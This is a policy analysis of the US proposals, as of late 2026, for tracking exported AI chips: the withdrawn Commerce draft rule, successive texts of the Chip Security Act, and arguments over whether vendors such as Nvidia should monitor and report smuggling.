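- **200,000 or more:** the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

In Nvidia's racks, 1,000 GB300s draw about two megawatts and 200,000 draw about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power plant. Even at the smallest tier, 1,000 GB300s have at least three times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a license for Chinese-owned customers.

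The exporter's new task was monitoring, which was required only for an exemption. A company that did not want to monitor a small installation could apply for a license instead. Alper and Nellis give Nvidia and AMD as examples of exporters, but Dell or Supermicro often ships the finished server abroad, and the duty would then have fallen on that company. The reported terms also left monitoring undefined, so it could have meant an hourly signal from each chip or a yearly letter from the customer.

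The buyer would have had to run the software that prevents clustering, presumably to stop anyone from placing ten orders of 900 chips, each small enough for the exemption, and joining them into a cluster of 9,000. But the buyer would control the machines running the software, so the exporter would have needed a way to tell if the buyer removed it.

The draft left everything else to governments, so it relied least on the vendor where the most computing power was at stake. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help the government deal with the diversion of chips to China. But he thought its license requirements were too broad, and that their worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment condition supports this suspicion,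 because a Saudi-funded data center in Texas would not help show where the chips in Riyadh are.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft", but BIS had already submitted it to the White House as a final rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce gave no reason in the official notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to achieve AI supremacy while protecting national security.

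Three days later another part of Commerce, the International Trade Administration, launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the program was a separate initiative that ran alongside the BIS rule and did not replace the draft. The rule BIS issued in November was narrower than the draft, requiring licenses for particular countries and customers instead of the whole world.

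### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every covered chip, or computer containing one, be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it went abroad. Location verification usually means estimating how far a chip is from a server at a known location by timing the signals between them.

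Anyone with a license or other authorization to export the chips would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they got "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, that a different user had it, or that somebody had tampered with it or tried to.

In a second stage, Commerce would have had to study additional mechanisms within a year. These included "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip is doing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The second phrase is broad enough to cover slowing a smuggled chip down or switching it off. If Commerce found any of them appropriate, it would have had to make them compulsory within another two years.

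This version would have given vendors the specific task of building location verification into a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Only the chip's designer can readily do this, although a reseller can put a label on a server.

### From one required method to a choice of several

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated July 15, 2025, changed the basic design. It doubled the first deadline to a year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by". The new wording matters because an auditor can help secure a chip by counting servers, without anything being built into the chip. The draft also listed audits and company certifications alongside location checks as acceptable mechanisms, although it still described the aim as location verification.

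The draft kept the duty to report diversion but added protections for vendors. It would not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or hardware-based location verification. Commerce could also waive any requirement, on seven days' notice to Congress, if foreign chips outside the requirement were still undermining the act after Commerce had issued a new foreign direct product rule to deal with them.

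The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later substitute by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga said the substitute would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country that exports advanced AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. Agreeing on who should provide that confidence is harder than agreeing on the aim, and the substitute left most of that decision to Commerce.

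*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the committee's text for making inspections optional and merely "periodic". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. An operator that knows auditors come every January can have the right number of servers in place that month. Rehman also assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines. That is plausible, but the move from 180 days to a year was already in the July 2025 draft.

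### The June 2026 text

Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the House's defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated June 28, sets out the whole scheme, including details that news reports about the act usually leave out. The quotations that follow come from this text. The negotiators may have changed it before December 8, so Congress may vote on different wording.

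The amendment covers chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, along with some related categories, if they are designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors and most network switch chips. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a chip security mechanism for any covered product that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That term means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce adds.

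The definition of a mechanism includes four kinds:

- **Audits:** "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination".
- **Certifications:** regular statements that all the chips "are accounted for", made by a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable.
- **Location checks:** "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", run through secure software or firmware.
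- **Anything else**, alone or in combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a destination of concern.

The certification option suits American cloud companies that run their own data centers abroad. They would have to show that they keep continuous and secure control over the chips and handle their operation, repair and disposal. The June text also lets Commerce accept certifications from other reliable entities, which the July 2025 draft did not. But the June text sets the control condition only for American companies and their subsidiaries, so Commerce would have to decide what to require of others, such as a Norwegian operator.

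The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the mechanisms after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and may choose differently for each region and company. For example, Commerce could accept certifications from Microsoft in Ireland, ask for location checks in Malaysia, and send auditors to a new cloud company in Indonesia that has just bought its first 5,000 chips.

A vendor's duties would depend almost entirely on which method Commerce chose. Location checks would require the vendor to write the software, keep it secure, and perhaps run the servers that measure the signals. Certification by a cloud company might require nothing of the vendor. The definition does not specify who conducts audits, so if Commerce chose them, the vendor might have to send its own staff, pay someone else to go, or only hand over a list of serial numbers.

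The amendment also does not specify which company must meet its main requirement, that a product "be secured." It directs Commerce to seek public comment on guidance about which "categories of persons" the rule should cover and how they should share information. The act does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to companies that only fabricate chips, so TSMC is likely to avoid them. Nvidia and AMD do not have this protection because they design the chips.

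### How long it would take

The June text sets deadlines for Commerce, all counted from the day the act becomes law. The table shows when each would fall if the president signed the same provisions on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress naming the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
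| Final rule, with the mechanisms required | One year | December 31, 2027 |
| First assessment of possible enhancements | Two years | December 31, 2028 |
| Any requirement to add those enhancements | Two years after that assessment | December 31, 2030 |

Commerce would have only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to collect comments and revise a technical regulation that affects companies around the world. It may act before these dates, but a busy agency has little reason to hurry. The full process is long for an industry in which Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two.

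The requirement also has two limits. Commerce may call only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a better method invented in mid-2027 might have to wait for the enhancement stage. The June amendment also requires reliable verification only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report, whereas the committee's March version, as Rehman quotes it, would have required it "to the maximum extent practicable". If Commerce did not want to burden vendors, it could recommend something modest and then be bound by nothing stronger.

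The enhancement stage is weaker than its equivalent in the original bill. Commerce would assess improvements every year for several years, but it "may" require them, whereas the 2025 bill used "shall". The list of methods to study no longer includes workload verification or changes to a smuggled chip's functionality. Commerce could still examine other ways to prevent unauthorized use, and it would have to estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat each method at scale. That estimate could be very useful, because a location check that costs $50 to defeat will not deter anyone stealing a $30,000 chip.

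### The duty to report

The original bill required reporting from companies with a license or other authorization. Under the June text, the final rule "may include a reporting requirement", so Commerce could leave it out. If it did, companies would still have their existing duties under the EAR but no new duty to report what a mechanism shows.

If Commerce includes it, the duty could reach further than the 2025 version in one respect. A company would have to inform BIS when a mechanism fails "to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has 1,000 servers that respond to a location check every day, and eight of them stop responding. Under the 2025 bill, the missed checks alone might not have been credible information that anyone had moved the servers. Under the June text, the missed checks could be reportable once the company had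 had "reasonable time" to investigate and repair the fault. Evidence of tampering would also be reportable.

The June duty is narrower in other respects. It concerns diversion to destinations of concern, while the 2025 bill covered any chip in the wrong place or with the wrong user. If the eight servers turned up with an unauthorized buyer in Bangkok, the 2025 bill would have required the license holder to report it. The June duty might not, if Commerce had not added Thailand to the list and the mechanism could show that the servers were there. Smugglers often move goods through a third country first, so BIS could miss an early warning.

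BIS would also gain the power to keep a record of each covered chip abroad, with its location and current end user. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand this information only from companies with a license or other authorization. The June text extends that power to cover anyone involved in a chip's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer". This is probably the most direct new obligation on vendors in the amendment. Even if Commerce chose audits and certifications over location checks, it could order Nvidia to supply what it knows about a chip and its user.

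### What the act leaves out

Under the June text, nothing in the act may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch or geofencing. News reports often describe the act as forbidding kill switches, but it would not prohibit Commerce from requiring them. Another clause preserves whatever authority Commerce already has under other laws.

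Similar language covers cybersecurity and hardware. The July 2025 draft would not have directed Commerce to require anything that might "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The later June text changes this to "meaningfully undermine", which allows a small loss of security. The July draft also would not have directed Commerce to require "hardware-based" location verification. The June text changes this to verification that "requires physical changes to hardware", so a method could use security features already in the chip.

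The act also does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. This spares American data centers, but a smuggler can buy servers from an American reseller and secretly ship them abroad. Exporting them without an approved mechanism would be illegal, but smugglers already ignore export law. The gap matters less if the vendor puts location software in every chip it makes, because the smuggled servers will have it too. If the mechanism is an audit, one in Malaysia will miss a smuggled server that is still recorded as being in Ohio. Chips already installed abroad also seem to fall outside the new requirement until someone reexports or transfers them.

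The Secretary of Commerce could waive any of the requirements. To do so, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the act does not cover. Congress would get a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven in the July 2025 draft. These conditions look demanding, but the Secretary would judge whether they had been met.

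Vendors might benefit from cooperating, because Commerce's reports to Congress would include any recommendations for relaxing export controls in countries where chips have approved mechanisms. The July 2025 draft went a little further by suggesting faster license processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. Neither text guarantees that vendors that cooperate will be able to sell more chips.

Any violation of the act or its rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, with the same fines and prison terms. The amendment also carries over that law's confidentiality rules and its exemption from most of the procedures companies use to challenge federal regulations in court. A vendor that objects to Commerce's choice of mechanism would therefore do better to say so during the comment period than to plan on suing afterward.

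### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The December 8 bill would also make the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite. That goes beyond the June amendment, which deals with where chips are, not who rents time on them.

Nvidia had begun to act before the text came out. It said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This resembles the act's location checks, but it covers one class of customer and Nvidia sets the terms. The announcement came days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate. Nvidia will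 now find it harder to argue that no vendor could carry out such checks, although a voluntary program for some customers is much easier to run than a legal requirement for all of them.

The table compares both proposals with sellers' present duties. The third column follows the June 2026 text.

| | Present duties | Commerce draft, withdrawn March 2026 | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who monitors chips after delivery** | Vendors have no general duty to do so. Data center operators do most of the continuing checks on customers. | The exporter, if it wants the exemption for fewer than 1,000 chips. | Whomever Commerce chooses in its rule, which could be the vendor, a cloud company or an auditor. |
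| **Who inspects** | US officials, through end-use checks. BIS also suggests that suppliers visit sites or hire auditors. | US export control officials, possibly, for installations of up to 200,000 chips. | Commerce may verify chips itself. It may also require audits, but the text does not name the auditor. |
| **What triggers action** | Knowledge of a violation, a red flag, or a transaction that needs a license. | The number of chips in the installation. | Export or transfer triggers the need for a mechanism. A failed check or tampering triggers a report if Commerce requires one. |
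| **What happens on failure** | The seller must not proceed with or service a sale it knows to be illegal. Violators face fines, loss of export rights or prosecution. | Without monitoring and the anti-clustering software, the exporter needs a license. | The company may have to report to BIS after time for repairs. Violations carry the existing export penalties. The act does not direct Commerce to have chips disabled. |

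## The case for making vendors police their chips

The Chip Security Act would leave Commerce to decide who keeps track of exported chips, but many of its supporters have the vendor in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, describes it as a bill to make "advanced chip manufacturers" adopt technical measures against smuggling. Its leading sponsors are Bill Huizenga, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips himself, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee. Researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP) and another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), have worked out much of the detail. Put together, the supporters' case has five premises:

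1. The vendor is upstream of every sale.
2. It controls the chip's firmware and drivers, and also support and warranties, so it keeps some hold over a chip it has sold.
3. It can watch chips more cheaply than BIS can.
4. It gains from sales that leak, or at least loses little, so without a legal duty it has little reason to look.
5. Reliable tracking would let the government allow more exports to trusted countries.

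The case also assumes that smuggling is large enough to justify the effort. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. The range is wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, because the researchers extrapolated from a small number of reported cases. But even 10,000 H100s would have 13 times the computing power that now triggers BIS's license requirement for a data center serving Chinese-owned customers.

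### What a vendor can see and control

Nvidia had an estimated 80% to 95% of the AI chip market in mid-2025, and all the evidence of smuggling that CNAS had found involved its chips. Requiring Nvidia alone to police its chips would therefore cover nearly every chip that matters. Nvidia also knows more about some buyers than its place in the supply chain suggests, because it often negotiates large orders together with the buyer and the server maker.

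The first premise depends partly on how far Nvidia can see past its own customers, and there is little public evidence about that. Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue reflects where customers were billed, but CNAS treated it as exports to Singapore and as a sign that some of the chips were going to China. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out from the company's filings that less than 2% of shipments went to Singapore in fiscal 2025. Nvidia evidently knew that the chips were going somewhere else, though not necessarily where they would end up. Because a vendor is first in the chain, it can still set useful conditions for everyone after it, even if it cannot see them all.

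A stronger argument for choosing the vendor is that it controls the firmware, which nobody else can easily change. CNAS proposes that vendors add location verification through a firmware update and set up trusted servers outside China. A chip's owner would decide when to run the check, and the vendor would learn only roughly where the chip was. Honest owners could use the check to clear themselves. If an owner in Malaysia can show that 990 of its 1,000 chips are outside China, the vendor and BIS know which ten to ask about.

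Foster has long said that vendors could do this. He told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). In November 2026 he said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March.

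Withholding support and warranties gives vendors less leverage, because it matters only if a smuggled chip needs something from the vendor after the sale. A buyer in Shenzhen who can run a server for three years on its original firmware and get it repaired locally has little need for Nvidia's help. Supporters of vendor enforcement would need evidence on how often smuggled servers break down and who fixes them.

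### Cost and incentive

The argument about cost starts with BIS's small budget and staff. In 2024 it had about $55 million to enforce export controls on all products, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CNAS estimated that chip smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS could on enforcing the AI chip controls. Nvidia, meanwhile, made $30 billion in profit in fiscal 2024. FDD Action concludes that BIS "cannot keep up" without technology that lets companies report diversion and rules that require them to do so. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also estimates that the bill would cost the government only about $12 million through 2031, or roughly $2 million a year.

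These figures show that BIS is short of money and Nvidia is not, but they do not show that Nvidia could do the job more cheaply. Showing that would require the cost of checking each chip, whoever pays it. Nvidia could plausibly do location checks more cheaply, because software that can check a thousand chips can check a million for not much more. Savings on site visits are doubtful, because a flight to Johor costs Nvidia's auditor as much as it costs a US official, and the official can at least ask the Malaysian government for help.

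Supporters also argue that vendors will not look hard for diverted chips unless they have to. CNAS says that existing rules give exporters a reason to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, beyond the limited checks needed to avoid legal trouble. Jensen Huang's public statements are at least consistent with this. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren accused him at the hearing of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. A milder explanation is that a company that does not track its chips will seldom find evidence that they were diverted.

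IFP goes further and says that chip companies "indirectly profit from chip smuggling". This is hard to reconcile with its claim that Nvidia cannot get enough chips made and has several willing buyers for each one. If that is right, a lawful customer would have bought any chip that went to a smuggler, probably at a similar price, so Nvidia gains little from smuggling. To show a real profit, supporters would need evidence that smugglers pushed up Nvidia's prices or bought chips it could not otherwise have sold. Warren has cited an allegation by Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, partly through smuggling, but Culper is a short seller and makes money if Nvidia's shares fall.

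Nvidia says illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Widespread smuggling can indeed hurt vendors by leading BIS to restrict sales to the countries the chips pass through, as it did with Malaysia and four others in November 2026. But the case for a duty does not depend on vendors profiting from smuggling, because a single diverted server costs a vendor nothing, while checking costs money, may lose a customer, and creates a record of what the company knew.

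This premise is in some tension with the conclusion. At the December hearing, Tim Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If they cannot, someone has to oversee the vendors' own checks. CNAS accepts this and proposes that Nvidia and other exporters give BIS and congressional committees confidential plans for screening customers. BIS would periodically verify that the exporters were following them. This would be much less work than inspecting data centers, but BIS would still need staff to do it.

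### The promise of more exports

Supporters also present tracking as a way to expand exports. When Cotton introduced the Senate bill, he said that better security would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology", according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025). The bill would put Congress on record that detecting smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The reasoning is that BIS restricts sales to places like Malaysia largely because it cannot tell what happens to the chips afterward, so it would have less reason to refuse sales if it could.

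IFP's version is "conditional export controls", under which chips that can prove their location would face lighter rules. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes specific limits. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s a year through a simplified procedure. The proposal would cut this to 200 in suspected smuggling hotspots and allow the other 1,500 only if the chips had a new high-security certification. A vendor that added the security features would therefore regain roughly the access it already had, which is a strong incentive to cooperate but less than the new markets that Cotton describes.

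The premise needs an example of the government loosening a control because it could track the chips. IFP found one precedent, a special authorization for data centers under the AI Diffusion Rule that required buyers to be able to verify where their chips were. BIS abolished it in November 2026. The Chip Security Act would only require Commerce to report on possible relaxations. The five countries that BIS now treats as diversion risks would be an obvious place to try the bargain, since a Malaysian cloud company might gladly accept location checks in return for a quick decision on its license application.

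### Weak, middle and strong duties

A weak duty would require vendors to know their customers and report suspicions. Sellers already have to do some of this, and the conditions on H200 sales to China go further. Warren relied on existing law in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June. Writing to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee, she argued that Nvidia may need to investigate more carefully where its products are at risk of diversion. She also asked whether the audit committee had reviewed Nvidia's customer checks and its "post-sale product monitoring" after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling.

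An example from IFP shows what a vendor can spot in its own orders. In early 2025, three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which were then legal to sell for most uses but not for large supercomputers. IFP calculated that the buyers would need about 500 separate data centers to stay within the limits, and said that Nvidia therefore had a duty to ask questions. CNAS also supports stronger customer checks. Some chip companies already do more than the law requires to keep their products out of Russia, by forbidding resale in their contracts and regularly auditing distributors. But CNAS thinks such steps are unlikely to reduce smuggling greatly on their own.

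Monitoring location is the middle form, and it has the most support. Huizenga, Foster, Cotton, FDD Action, CNAS and IFP back it, as does John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. The Trump administration endorsed the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The next month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said officials were discussing changes to software or to the chips themselves for "better location-tracking", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The backers disagree about how to bring it about. Cotton and Huizenga want a legal requirement, and in a letter of March 2026 they asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start on one before their bill passed. IFP would rather reward vendors with easier exports. CNAS wants vendors to build the feature and BIS to make regular proof of location a condition of importing chips.

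The strong version of this proposal would have vendors audit sites and cut off support to customers who fail. Its backers mostly want only parts of it. The Chip Security Act allows for audits but does not assign them to vendors. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, though he admitted this would be more complex. CNAS suggests that Nvidia refuse to sell to partners that do not screen their own customers. This would cut off future chips but leave installed ones running. CNAS has little faith in inspections, and describes a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data center to house 2,400 H100s for a few weeks, in case Nvidia's inspectors came, before sending them on to China.

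Vendors already cannot legally service chips they know were smuggled. A strong duty would therefore matter most when a vendor doesn't know whether chips were smuggled, because an owner has refused a visit or a server has stopped responding. Those servers will include some that are in China and some that only have a faulty network card.

### Replies to two objections

CNAS proposes rules for vendors that would also cover the third parties from whom smugglers usually buy. It thinks most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips, so it would have Nvidia require server makers and distributors to check their customers, and they would require the same of the resellers they supply. Everyone in the chain would also have to notify BIS within a month of any transfer of more than 100 controlled computers or boards that involves a foreign party or place. That threshold looks high, since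 100 eight-chip servers hold 800 chips.

Passing duties down the supply chain works only until the first dishonest company, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that insiders at one of Nvidia's main partners were part of the scheme. Location checks work better because they stay with the chip however often it is resold. Cotton and Huizenga make this argument from the same indictment in *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026), though they concede that "no tool is foolproof". According to their letter, the defendants used hair dryers to remove the labels from real servers and stuck them on dummies to fool auditors. A dummy with a real serial number would still fail a location check because it has no chip to answer the signal.

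Another response is to accept the objection and give the duty to someone else. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. This would put the checks closer to where chips go missing, but it would do less to stop a buyer who receives the servers properly and moves them six months later.

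The other objection is that vendors are not police. Supporters reply that BIS already relies on exporters for much of its enforcement, as governments rely on banks to report suspicious payments. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute has argued that powerful AI chips should have at least as good a chain of custody as an Amazon package, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. But Amazon stops tracking a package once it reaches the customer, and the dispute is over what vendors should do after delivery.

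Tim Fist of IFP, who also worked on the CNAS estimates, gives a better reply. He told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would separate the chips that smugglers very likely have not touched from those that deserve a closer look. The vendor would supply the list, and officials would still investigate and decide on penalties. That answers the objection to the weak and middle forms fairly well. It does not answer the objection to cutting off support, because the vendor would be penalizing a customer before any official had found a violation. Unless the rules provided for an appeal, an innocent cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could complain only to Nvidia.

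## The case against giving vendors that job

Nvidia opposes a legal duty to track its chips. The company and its trade association argue that built-in controls could make chips less secure, that Congress would be requiring technology nobody has tested at scale, and that enforcement is the government's job. Some of Nvidia's harshest critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, also have doubts about such a duty, because they don't expect a company to look hard for wrongdoing by its best customers.

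### Security and trust

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* gives the fullest version of the security argument. Nvidia published it on August 5, 2025, five days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. If the US government can use one, or can switch off a chip, so can anyone who steals the government's credentials or finds a flaw in the mechanism. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of safeguards so that one failure does not bring it down. A kill switch is a single point of failure, and the owner cannot remove it if it is built into the hardware.

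Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have held a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could decrypt messages. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and the government abandoned it after a public backlash. Nvidia concludes that a backdoor is dangerous whatever its purpose, and that customers lose confidence in a product once they know it has one.

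*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that a location check is different because it would place a chip within about 50 miles without reading its data or slowing it down, and the owner would control the software. The Fund quotes Nvidia's statement that software features "controlled by the user" are not backdoors, but it omits the word "optional", which Nvidia put before "software features". A check that the law requires is not optional, even if the owner decides when to run it.

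The Fund also says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill in much the same way. That overstates the protection, since the June 2026 text does not prohibit Commerce from requiring a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. Whoever runs that system could refuse permission, which would work much like a kill switch. Nvidia's security argument is therefore fairly weak against a location check alone, but much stronger against the licensing system Foster wants to add.

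### Whether the technology is ready

In early March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that it called new, untested and possibly infeasible. It warned that rushing such mandates into law could damage trust in American chips and undercut efforts to sell American AI technology abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga had already tried to address the first complaint. His August 2025 amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have limited Commerce to technology that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act became law, though this would protect vendors only if Commerce judged feasibility well.

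Trade associations want tests at a global scale before Congress requires anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. It cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, as does *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. A prototype shows that the method can work when the chip's owner cooperates. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work against a smuggler trying to defeat it, or across a million chips with the usual number of broken network cards. A year-long trial in one country would give better evidence than either side has offered.

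The associations also point out that many data centers are "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks. A chip there cannot answer a signal from a distant server. The Fund replies that the act would let Commerce accept audits or a company's certification instead. That meets the objection, but air-gapped sites would then depend on methods that are easier to fool.

Foster says Nvidia privately called the tracking feasible. If he is right, the industry would struggle to defend calling it infeasible. His account is one politician's memory of technical discussions, but it fits a public remark that the Fund attributes to Nvidia, that location software is "technically feasible to develop". Foster told his interviewer that he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. The industry can still fairly call the tracking untested, because a company can know how to build something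 without knowing how well it will work in practice.

Not every business with an interest in the bill shares the chipmakers' view of it. A group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it in June, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). Those companies might well win contracts if the bill passed.

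### How Nvidia's account of smuggling changed

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. His reasons were that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". Weight is a poor defense against smuggling, since freight companies routinely move heavier things. The self-monitoring argument is stronger for large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose, than for a reseller that may close within a year.

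Warren and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, took up these remarks in March 2026, after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling. According to Nellis, they wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huang's denials "were not simply wrong in hindsight", because press reports at the time contradicted them. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee posted, cites a Bloomberg report, published two months before Huang spoke, that Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips. The senators asked Lutnick to find out whether Nvidia's statements were materially false and influenced licensing decisions.

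Nvidia no longer denied that diversion was happening. It told 3DTested, a technology site, that it gave no service or support to diverted systems and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective".

By December 3, 2026, Huang had given up that position as well. "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," he wrote in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He called the problem too complex and asked for a partnership between industry and government in which Nvidia would share information. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), he also told the senators that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. If he became aware before May, that contradicts what he said then. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia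 chips have been smuggled* (2026) adds that Nvidia's general counsel had given House members contradictory testimony the day before.

Nvidia has changed its account of the facts more than its view of who is responsible. In 2025 Huang relied on buyers to monitor themselves. In 2026 he told the senators that the government "sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. In his testimony he mentioned the company's monitoring software and new compliance posts, but he did not ask Congress to require their use.

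Supporters of a vendor duty can accept nearly everything in that testimony. None proposes making Nvidia solely responsible for stopping smuggling, and a complicated supply chain is a reason to attach the check to the chip. They also doubt the government could stop smuggling without help. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says stopping smugglers has proved "almost impossible" for BIS because it has so few resources.

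### The seller as investigator

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the December hearings illustrated "the risks of outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". The basic problem is that vendors profit from the customers they would investigate. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024, according to a November 11 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The Justice Department is reportedly investigating the company over diversion. If a vendor's own investigators find against a customer that large, the vendor loses the revenue and has to explain its earlier shipments, so even an honest employee has a reason to accept a weak explanation.

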